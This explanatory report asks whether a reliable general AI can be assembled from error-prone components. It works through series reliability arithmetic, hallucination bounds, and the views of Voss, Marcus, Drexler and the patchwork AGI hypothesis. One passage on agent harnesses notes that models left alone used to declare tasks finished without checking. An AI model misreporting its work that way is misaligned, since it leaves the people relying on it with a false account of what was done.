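# Can a reliable general AI be assembled from error-prone narrow subsystems?

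## What the question asks

Engineers build most complicated things by composition, which means connecting components so that some use the outputs of others. Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems are now built this way. For example, one model searches for documents, another reads them, an ordinary program does the arithmetic, and a third model writes up the result. Each of these components makes mistakes, because fallible people built it and any data it learned from had faults. The question is whether such components can be combined into a system that is both reliable and general, meaning that it can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do, including new ones. If they cannot, a reliable general AI will need some fundamentally new way of removing errors.

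*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a system that writes a financial analysis. An orchestrator, which divides the task and combines the results, sends one agent to find news and company filings. An agent is an AI model that acts in a series of steps, using tools and reacting to what comes back. A second agent extracts revenue and net income from the filings, a third runs code to look for trends, and the orchestrator turns it all into a summary. This report's running example is a simpler assistant that does financial analysis with four components, none of which could do it alone: a reader that turns annual reports into clean text, an extractor that picks out the figures, a calculator that works out growth rates, and a writer that composes the report.

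### Narrow and general

The textbook definition of narrow AI is intelligence confined to a single task or domain. A calculator fits this definition perfectly, but a language model, which learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word, fits it badly because its one domain, language, includes law, chemistry and cookery. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) rejects the textbook definition for this reason. It instead judges narrowness by how much of the adapting is left to people when the task changes, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. Voss and Jovanović (2023) had made much the same distinction in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*, where they describe a narrow system as one that solves one type of problem at a time and relies on the programmer's intelligence to fit it to that problem. Voss was one of three researchers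 who coined the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2002 for the opposite kind of system.

Generality comes in degrees. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two-way division into narrow and general that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 with a later five-level scheme from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who thought the two-way division too crude. Breadth and skill can also vary separately. George Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Many definitions of general AI set both breadth and skill at a human level. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard.

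A component is any part that does one bounded kind of task, whether it is a specialised model, a program or a general model in a narrow role. In a present-day version of the assistant, the reader, the extractor and the writer may well be one general model given three sets of instructions, but each still counts as a component.

How well a component performs also depends on what surrounds it. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI models on unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside two different pieces of software. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 98.6% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. At the low setting the gap was wider, 17.5% against 98.0%. A model's success rate therefore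 always depends on the system it was tested in, and moving the model into a new assembly may raise or lower it.

### General, reliable, flawless

Three separate questions hide in the one at the top. Would the assembled system be general? Would it be reliable? Could it be flawless?

The four-component assistant might be extremely reliable and still useless for anything but financial reports. Another system could attempt every task a person can do and get a fifth of them wrong. Flawlessness is a stricter requirement than generality or reliability, because it means making no errors on any task in scope. An assistant that is right 99.9999% of the time is not flawless, since it will get an average of one report in a million wrong. An argument that some errors will always remain therefore rules out flawlessness but leaves open whether the system can be reliable.

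Writers on AI often combine the question of whether a system is general with the question of whether it is reliable. Voss and Jovanović list reliability among the hard requirements for human-level AGI, so by their definition an unreliable system cannot qualify. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, considers greater consistency essential before AGI arrives, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022) paired two long-standing problems, getting AI to be reliable and getting it to cope with unusual circumstances. Combining the questions makes some sense, because a system that breaks down on unfamiliar input is both less general and less reliable than one that does not.

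Still, the two properties can change separately. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of agent tasks, with each task run five times. Accuracy climbed over that period, but reliability rose only a little. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The paper uses "reliability" more broadly than engineers usually do, to cover consistency, robustness to small changes, awareness of likely failure and the severity of the harm done. It keeps reliability separate from the success rate because a success rate cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tenth of its tasks from one that fails on a random tenth. Two sets of tasks are limited evidence for a claim about the whole industry, but they show that one property can improve without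 an equal improvement in the other.

The question must also specify which system is supposed to be general. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. It also cautions that what several systems achieve together is not automatically an ability of any one of them. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra formalised and verified it. An assembly, by contrast, is judged as a whole, so a gap in one component does no harm if another component fills it.

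### The series formula

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions. The best-known result about it came from work on the German V-1 missile. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s all failed, despite high-quality parts and close attention to detail. The developers called in Robert Lusser as a consultant, and he worked out why missiles built from good parts had failed.

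Suppose that a system has *n* components and succeeds only if every one of them does. Engineers call this a series system, whatever the physical layout. The probability that all succeed is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, times the probability that the third succeeds given that the first two did, and so on. That much is true of any system of the kind. Now add the assumption of independence, that the success of one component tells us nothing about the success of another. Each conditional probability becomes the component's own reliability, and the reliability of the whole is

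R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

or simply pⁿ when every component has the same reliability *p*. A University of Texas textbook chapter, *Reliability* (2002), works the sum for a stereo with a CD player at 0.97, an amplifier at 0.99 and two speakers at 0.98 each. The product is 0.92, lower than the figure for the worst part.

| Reliability of each component | 4 components | 10 components | 100 components |
|---|---|---|---|
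| 90% | 66% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99% |

The four-component assistant, with each component right 99 times in 100, produces a faulty report about one time in 25. With ten such components, about one report in ten would be faulty, and with a hundred, most would be. When the total failure rate is small, it is roughly the sum of the components' failure rates. For a hundred components to be 99% reliable together, each must therefore fail about a hundredth as often as the whole, or about once in 10,000 reports.

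Much of the sceptical case depends on these numbers, but the formula behind them leaves out redundancy, checking and recovery. With redundancy, several components do the same job. If the stereo needs only one working speaker, the pair has a reliability of 0.9996 and the reliability of the whole rises to 0.96. In the assistant, nothing checks the extractor's misreading before it reaches the calculator, although a verifier (a component that accepts or rejects another's work) might catch it. The formula also treats a first failure as final, whereas an agent may detect that a file did not open and try again. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats recoverability as a separate dimension of reliability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory.

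The reliability of the whole also depends on whether its components fail independently. Suppose that ten components, each 99% reliable, all fail on the same badly scanned filings. The whole then succeeds 99% of the time. If no two ever fail on the same filing, it succeeds 90% of the time. Independent failures give 90.4%, which is close to the worst case. With a hundred components, the success rate can be anywhere from zero to 99%, and the formula's 37% is only the value for independent failures. Shared errors therefore make a series system more reliable, but they severely weaken redundancy, which works only when one component is right where another is wrong.

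The formula gives a baseline for an assembly with no defences, not a forecast for any particular assembly. How far a real assembly departs from that baseline depends a good deal on what kind of errors its components make.

### Kinds of error

If the extractor processes the same filing ten times, it might return a revenue of 1,340 nine times and 1,430 once. This is a random error, meaning that it varies from one attempt to the next, so repetition can expose it. It comes mainly from training, which leaves a language model with a range of probabilities for the next word, from which the software picks one at random. Rabanser and colleagues turned off this random sampling for every model that allowed it, but runs of the same task still produced different results. They attributed such differences to factors like rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

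Suppose instead that the extractor ignores the brackets accountants use to mark a loss, and so reads every loss as a profit. It will give the same wrong answer each time it reads that filing, so asking again won't expose the mistake. Some systematic errors like this come from gaps in the data. Marcus describes a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign. The system recognised people, and it recognised stop signs in their usual places, but it did not slow down for the unfamiliar combination. Other systematic errors come from the people who write the programs. The Texas chapter gives the example of a spacecraft with three computers that vote on each answer. Voting doesn't help if all three run the same faulty program. Training can also cause systematic errors, because a model that has learned to produce probable text may supply a probable figure where the filing gives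 none.

Researchers disagree about how the errors of current models divide between the two kinds. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models each question at least 30 times and split the total error into bias, the part that stays the same, and variance, the part that changes. On science questions, coding tasks and safety questions, variance made up a larger share of the error as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. That would make assembly easier, because random errors are easier to catch. But *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) argues that the measure overstates the random share. Whenever a model's most common answer is right, bias is zero and all the error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times in nine on every question therefore gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight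 times in nine gets 0.125.

The objection weakens the case for using the measure to gauge how erratic a model is, or to compare strong models with weak ones. It does less to weaken the case for catching errors by repetition, since a mistake that occurs one time in nine is the kind that a second and third attempt would reveal.

People make the errors in the specification, which is the precise statement of what counts as correct. Suppose a client asks for revenue growth and nobody has decided whether to include a business that the company bought halfway through the year. The reader, extractor, calculator and writer may all follow their instructions exactly, and the report will still mislead. Every *p* in the formula equals one, and so does R. Such errors are not rare even where researchers have tried to be exact. Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks, one of which simulates customer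 service for an airline. An earlier audit had found wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the models' measured accuracy rose. A measured value of *p* is therefore only as good as the specification behind the test. The kinds of error also overlap. A wrong label is a person's mistake about what is correct, and a model that trains on enough wrong labels will repeat the mistake as a systematic error.

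### Three positions

Sceptics hold that connecting fallible components cannot remove their errors, and that reliable general AI needs new foundations. No single author seems to defend this position in full, though Marcus defends part of it, as do Voss and Jovanović. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues instead that general intelligence can consist of many AI services working together, and Tomašev and colleagues think that AGI may well first appear as such a patchwork. A third view is that one general model will do better than any collection of specialists, because the less powerful each service is, the harder it becomes to combine the services into something that can compete with a unified agent. Richard Ngo raised this difficulty with Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* (2019).

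## The case that assembly cannot remove the errors

Set out in full, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. Every component contains errors, which it inherits from the people who built it and from the data it learned from.
2. Connecting components multiplies those errors and adds new ones.
3. The people who build the connections are fallible too, so nobody can count on them to take the errors out again.
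4. A flawless general system therefore needs a new foundation.

Voss, in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, comes closest to making this whole argument. He thinks that language models are inherently unreliable, that their errors multiply over a series of steps and that general AI needs a different design, but his standard is a competent human, which is well short of flawless. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, criticises how people connect different kinds of AI, yet he has argued for 25 years that connecting them is the right approach. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith go further than the argument, because they believe no foundation, old or new, could support a general AI. The most precise result about errors from data comes from two computer scientists who warn against concluding that such errors are inevitable.

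### Intelligence borrowed from the designer

In *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI*, an essay for Towards Data Science, Voss argues that a narrow system works because its designers have already used their own ingenuity to solve the problem. Even when the system learns from examples, people choose and label the examples, pick the architecture and tune the settings for one application. Whoever builds an extractor for annual reports finds out how accountants mark a loss and makes the extractor recognise it. When a company adopts a new layout, a person has to deal with that too. Connecting the extractor to a calculator and a writer doesn't help, because their designers were solving other problems, and the assembly has no ingenuity of its own to apply to a task they did not foresee.

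Voss adds that engineers cannot combine narrow systems because their methods and forms of data differ too much, and that memory, reasoning and the ability to learn from a single example can't be "bolted on" afterwards. He regards the modular design that engineers favour as the opposite of what general intelligence requires. Voss and Jovanović make a similar complaint about cognitive architectures, which are attempts to build all the essential structures of a mind into one system. They also describe a "Narrow AI Trap", in which researchers who set out to build a general system come under pressure for quick results and end up using their own intelligence to beat a benchmark.

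The claim that the parts will not fit together has become less convincing. Language models take in and produce text and code, so one can pass work to another, or to an ordinary program, without sharing its architecture. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), whose author builds such systems for companies, developers wrote rules for each case until 2025 and used the model only to draft text or extract a figure. Now the model supplies the subject knowledge, and the program around it, called the harness, manages tools, permissions and memory.

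Memory added to a model also helps more than Voss's essay suggests. On ARC Prize's puzzle games, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% in a minimal harness and 99.1% in one adapted to the memory functions Google had designed for the model. Remembering things through a game falls far short of learning a profession from books, which is the test Voss sets. He is also right that neither a long prompt nor a searchable archive changes the model itself.

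*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) argued that neural networks are a poor basis for general AI, whoever assembles them. One example was AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II but at first could not adapt to maps outside the set it knew. That was a fair description of a system from 2019, but neural networks have since become much better at unfamiliar tasks. The best score on the ARC Prize games, which the models had never seen, rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November, in the same minimal harness.

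### Errors that survive perfect data

A language model trained on perfect data would still make errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves this for one kind of fact. People who say that models inherit errors from data usually mean bad data, as when a model reads enough conspiracy theories to repeat some of them.

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" assumes an unchanging world and training documents that are drawn independently, contain no falsehoods, and state at most one fact each. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule would let anyone work them out, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday.

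The proof starts from an old statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear exactly once, many others must have narrowly missed being in it. The share that appears once is in fact a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new. A model that predicts text well has to allow for this, so it gives about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It has no means of telling the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are vastly more numerous, so when it generates such a statement it is nearly always wrong. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

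hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where M is the share of facts that appear exactly once and *n* is the number of documents. A model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes.

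The formula also assumes regularity, meaning that all the unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this assumption, the bound becomes vacuous once the training corpus is large enough. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the relation between the quantities varies considerably with model type, model size and the data. The formula is therefore a better guide to what raises the hallucination rate than to its exact value.

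A later result covers models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, related producing true statements to recognising them. Take a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and use the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

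error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudgement) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. A calibrated model that cannot tell true statements from false ones will therefore produce false ones. For arbitrary facts, again with a probability of at least 99%, the result becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of the *N* training examples whose question appears with an answer only once, and *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once in 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model will get at least 18% wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the correction terms are so large that the bound gives no information. The bound is close to the best possible for large *N*, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a way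 to train a calibrated model whose error rate is hardly above *s*.

All this applies most strongly to a base model, the product of the first stage of training. That stage pushes a model towards calibration, because scaling some of a badly calibrated model's probabilities up or down would improve its score. Later training can reduce both calibration and hallucination, as happened after OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.

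The bound also doesn't apply to every kind of statement. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts repeated in its training data, or to get systematic matters such as arithmetic wrong. They saw no clear argument that a model must make things up when working from a document, since checking against the document could filter out the mistakes. These exceptions cover most of what the financial assistant does, because the extractor works from the filing and growth rates are arithmetic. The writer would risk hallucinating if it added from memory the year in which an obscure finance director joined the company.

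A model can also decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This assembly of two narrow components is extremely reliable but far from general. Other theorists, whose work the paper cites, have proved for broad classes of languages that a model which generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. The mathematics therefore supports the sceptics in one respect, because a system that learns only from examples can't be both completely broad and completely accurate.

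How often real models should decline to answer depends partly on what people reward. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guessed would outscore an otherwise identical model that didn't. They suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, then giving one point for a right answer and deducting nine for a wrong one. The test designers had passed on a fault of their own, as the sceptical argument would predict, but they can correct it by changing the marking.

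Voss doubts that a language model can recognise when it does not know something, but there is evidence that it can. Kalai and Vempala cite several studies in which researchers identified hallucinations from a model's own probabilities or by asking it further questions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Comparing the dates would have been enough to show that they could not be trusted.

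### What the connections add

Voss illustrates how errors multiply with a customer-support agent that has to obtain information from the customer, apply the company's rules, update its records and so on. If each step is 95% accurate, accuracy falls to 66% after eight steps, which he considers unacceptable for even moderately critical work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a related argument about the successive words of a single answer.

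The figure comes from the series formula with *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 8, which assumes that the steps fail independently and that nothing catches a failure. If a check caught four errors in five and the agent then redid those steps correctly, each step would be 99% accurate and the eight together would be 92% accurate. Voss knows about such remedies, including using one model to monitor another, but he expects little from them. He says that outside controls tend to make a system less useful as they make it more reliable.

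Developers' experience is more encouraging than that. According to the Infobae article, a model left alone for ten steps used to declare a task finished without checking, forget the middle of a long job, or fail to recover when a tool returned an error. These faults still occur, but less often, partly because the models improved and partly because the harness now runs checks before it marks a task as finished, keeps notes outside the model, and gives subtasks to fresh copies of the model.

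Sometimes connecting a model to a programmed rule removes an error altogether. In 2024 OpenAI wanted a model to give its answers in an exact format, like a form with fixed fields. Training alone achieved this 93% of the time in the company's test, and adding a rule that blocked any departure from the format raised the figure to 100%. Marcus complained in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) that language models hallucinate even when told not to. That is a good reason to put a rule in the program instead of in the instructions. A model may ignore a request never to refund more than $500, but it cannot get past a limit in the software that makes the payment. Such rules are limited, though, because a correctly formatted record can still contain the wrong revenue figure.

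The people who write the rules can make mistakes. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its assistant for programmers, and blamed human error. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, nearly all of it software around the model. Marcus found a file at the centre with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested twelve levels deep. He called the symbolic part of the system "a mess" and repeated the call he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had made in 2019 for major advances in software engineering. The code is the best illustration of the claim that fallible people build the connections, but it does little to show that the connections make the system less reliable. In the same essay, Marcus describes Claude Code as the biggest advance since the language model and attributes this to its combination of a neural network and classical, rule-based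 programming.

### Whether anyone can model a mind

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that general AI is impossible, an objection that applies as much to one large model as to an assembly. As Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, their argument starts from the claim that the human brain is a complex system. By this they mean that its behaviour depends on more than the last step or two and that averaging over time loses essential information. They also claim that engineers can achieve human-level intelligence only by emulating the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do, and that nobody can construct such a model of a complex system.

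In a comment on *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argues that a neural network works only if its training data vary in the same way as the cases it will handle, and that no dataset is representative of human intelligence in general. Landgrebe and Smith also hold self-driving cars to a very high standard, "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof", which they consider unattainable where complex systems are involved.

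Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems. This falls short of proving impossibility, because some future mathematics might be able to. For the halting problem, there is such a proof, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof, and at the crucial point they rely on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

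He also argues that engineers don't need to emulate a brain and can aim for the same results by other means. Every model leaves something out, and people also get around with incomplete models of the world. Human drivers have accidents, so the test for self-driving cars is whether they have fewer serious accidents, not whether they have none.

Rapaport has the stronger argument here, and later developments support it. The book argued that nobody could even begin to collect the data for a network that responded appropriately in any conversation. By July 2023, Rapaport could reply that ChatGPT arguably responded this way, although he did not think it understood what it was saying. He recommended combining such models with symbolic programs that already did some of what the models could not, which amounts to support for assembly.

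### The foundations on offer

Voss proposes what he calls Cognitive AI, a system that learns concepts one at a time, as it goes along, and can reason about its own thinking. His company, Aigo, is developing a version called INSA (Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture), so he is recommending his own product. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss reports that a team of 12 has focused on general AI since late 2024 and that the commercial version has earned more than $100 million. Neither figure measures how often the technology makes mistakes, though the revenue shows that customers found it useful.

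Marcus's original proposal, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), was a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, as ordinary programs do. He argued that people had already recorded much of the world's knowledge in symbols, and that neural networks still struggled with arithmetic. He also argued that symbolic programs reasoned more dependably and lent themselves to formal proof, and that a hybrid might be easier to inspect than a network alone. He pointed to a recent competition in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program had beaten the best neural network by three to one. He wrote that general AI would have to be like stainless steel, stronger and more reliable than any of its constituents, so he must have thought that a whole can be better than its parts.

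The industry has since built hybrids on a large scale, but Marcus now considers them only a beginning. He wants systems with explicit knowledge, better reasoning and world models (internal representations of how things are and how they change). Infobae reports that in November 2026 he said that the rules companies add to their models are only patches and that "we have to start from zero". He is less categorical about mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) allowed that OpenAI's new system could be a real step towards general AI or just a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs.

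Marcus called it "truly, genuinely amazing" when the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. But in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he attributed much of the success to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean and to a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Medicine and business have no equivalent, and Marcus still considers current AI too untrustworthy for many applications. Some researchers would make formal verification the new foundation and require a proof that each piece of software meets its specification.

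### From fallible parts to a fallible whole

Fallible components, connections and builders do not make assembly hopeless, because a system can fail either more or less often than its parts. If a stereo needs only one working loudspeaker, a pair is more reliable than either one alone. In the 1950s John von Neumann showed that a computer could be more reliable than its components.

To save the argument, a sceptic must also claim that the components make the same mistakes, or that none of them can detect another's. Voss's doubts about using one model to monitor another amount to such a claim. It is true of some mistakes but not others. A simple program can check that a company's assets equal its liabilities plus shareholders' equity, and so catch a misreading that upsets the balance, but no such program can determine whether the client wanted the newly acquired business included in the revenue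 figure.

The demand for flawlessness is also a problem for the sceptics' own proposals. Fallible people would have to build the new foundation too, and it would have to learn from the same imperfect records, so if inherited errors rule out a flawless assembly, they also rule out a flawless INSA. A sceptic can avoid this problem by asking only for the reliability of a competent person, as Voss does. The dispute is then about how many errors an assembly makes and how many of them its checks catch. The sceptics' main figure for this is Voss's 95%, which he offers as an illustration rather than a measurement.

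## The case for assembling general intelligence from parts

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, gives the classic argument for building complicated things out of parts. Simon observed that complex systems are very often hierarchies, meaning that their subsystems have subsystems of their own. Cells form tissues and tissues form organs, much as sentences form paragraphs and paragraphs form chapters. A hierarchy in this sense does not need one part to control the others. To explain why hierarchies are so common, Simon told a story about two watchmakers.

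### Hora and Tempus

Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the phone, and he has to start again. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together by themselves, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When the phone rings, he has to redo only the subassembly he was working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

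Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call. The probability of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000, which is the series formula with *n* = 1,000. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each takes only ten parts, and 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.9. Simon compared the two men by multiplying three ratios:

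- Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies as Tempus.
- An interruption costs Tempus the work of about 100 parts and Hora the work of about five, so Tempus loses 20 times as much.
- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Dividing 20 × 20,000 by 111 gives roughly 4,000, so Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish each watch. This estimate is rough because it assumes that each of Hora's attempts takes five parts' work, although most succeed and take ten. An exact calculation on the same assumptions shows that Tempus adds about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170, a ratio of nearly 2,000. Simon warned against taking the number seriously when he applied the story to evolution. He concluded that the time needed to produce something complex depends on the number of stable intermediate forms along the way.

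Hora is no more careful than Tempus, and his phone rings just as often. He needs more successful steps, 1,110 instead of 1,000, but not all in a row. Likewise, if the financial assistant saves the extractor's figures once they pass a check, a crash in the writer loses only the writer's work. MAKER, a 2025 system that votes on every move of a very long task, takes this principle about as far as it can go.

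The story leaves out undetected errors, though. A watchmaker always knows when the phone has rung, but Hora could fit the wrong gear without noticing. If the subassembly held together anyway, the mistake would go into the watch. Stable subassemblies therefore limit the damage from errors that somebody detects, but preserve those that go unnoticed.

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied a similar idea to thought. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which can think. When a child stacks blocks, one process calls on others that find a block, grasp it and put it on the tower. Minsky called these processes agents, though they are far simpler than today's AI agents. He believed that intelligence comes from their variety and connections rather than from any single principle.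 This was a theory about people, and he had little experimental evidence for it. If he was right, however, human intelligence, the only general intelligence anyone has yet studied closely, is assembled from simple parts.

### A service that develops new services

Drexler begins with what people want from AI, such as a translation, a proof or the design of a spacecraft. He calls each of these a service, and in his model, comprehensive AI services, the general intelligence is the whole collection of them. No single service needs every ability, but the collection needs a way to keep adding abilities, so it has to include the service of developing new services. Drexler breaks that job down into ordinary engineering tasks: deciding what the new service should do, designing and building it, testing it, putting it to use, and improving it from experience.

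A service that develops new components is the best available answer to Voss's complaint that a narrow system only applies its designers' ingenuity. Suppose a client asks the financial assistant to value a mine from geological surveys, which none of its four components can read. The development service would identify the missing ability, build a component that has it, test that component on surveys with known answers and connect it to the rest. Voss would say that a person has to do all this, but Drexler expects AI research to be automated step by step, until people mainly provide goals and oversight.

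A sceptic may reply that a service able to develop any other service is just a general AI under another name. Drexler would accept part of this, since he says that "comprehensive" in his model's name means much the same as "general" in AGI, and that both designs need the same functions. But in the traditional picture of AGI, one agent both learns new skills and uses them, and its learning is hidden. In Drexler's model, the development system is separate from its products, so engineers can examine and test both, and the products don't need to be able to modify themselves. His case is thus more about how to organise general intelligence than about how to achieve it. Ngo doubted whether a collection organised this way could compete with a unified agent, and Drexler later replied to him.

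Critics had also objected that dividing a system into specialised parts would make it expensive to develop. Drexler thinks they are wrong to start from a single all-purpose mind and consider the cost of dividing it, because engineers normally start with components and connect them. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers has separate components for vision, planning, recognising speech and working out what it means, none of which had to be split off from a larger system.

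Drexler also based an argument on how AI systems are trained. In 2019 some of the most impressive systems came from end-to-end training, in which a whole system learns directly from its final results. Drexler asked how anyone could train a single system that way to converse, drive and do AI research, when researchers still struggled to transfer skills between similar games. He thought a component would do better if it learned one thing thoroughly and in many settings. For example, a system that learns only from driving may never learn to expect a child to chase a ball into the road, because this seldom happens. A component with a broad knowledge of how people behave, including how often children chase balls in playgrounds, would serve the car better. The components in Drexler's model may therefore know a great deal, even though each has a limited job.

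This argument has held up unevenly. A single language model can now converse, write programs and read company accounts, which is more transfer between skills than Drexler's reasoning suggested. Yet general models still benefit from narrow components. Anthropic describes a test in which a research team asked several AI agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve genetic sequences from NCBI Virus, a database virologists use for surveillance and developing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models did not consistently reach the accuracy the work required. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team added gget virus, a retrieval program that always returns the same result for the same request.

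### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Drexler described a system that engineers might choose to build. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues suggested that a similar system could emerge without anyone intending it. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone.

The hypothesis starts from the uneven abilities of current models, which may solve a doctoral-level problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Agents also differ in their tools and surrounding software. Software that makes an agent reason like an accountant will improve its accounting and may make it worse at other things, so even agents that run on the same model can become specialists. An agent can pass a task it does badly to another with more skill or better tools. If no such agent exists, several can divide the task,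 restate it or work on it together.

All this requires the agents to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, which let agents find and use tools or one another. They think the spread of such standards may contribute as much to general capability as improvements in the agents themselves. An orchestrator would help, and a much better one could produce general capability suddenly. But the network might not need one, because agents could borrow or buy skills from each other.

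The hypothesis also rests partly on economics. The most advanced models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the price of the best models fell sharply, a specialised model might still be slightly cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect demand to create many kinds of specialised agents and systems that direct each task to the right one. How quickly this happens will depend on the cost of connecting and deploying the agents.

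This is a good explanation of why people would use specialists, but it doesn't show that the specialists would make fewer errors. A business that settles for "good enough" has usually accepted more mistakes to save money, so a network built from such choices may be broad and cheap without being especially reliable. The paper's evidence of patchiness is also becoming outdated. It cites a finding that most models could not complete software tasks that would take a person three hours, but the best models now handle much longer ones.

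A patchwork AGI would be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that any group of agents completes, and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They could also look for clusters of agents that keep exchanging large amounts of information and so act as a lasting core. If the change is gradual, the trend in these measures may be more informative than any threshold. A network that included people would still count as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow jobs, such as physical work.

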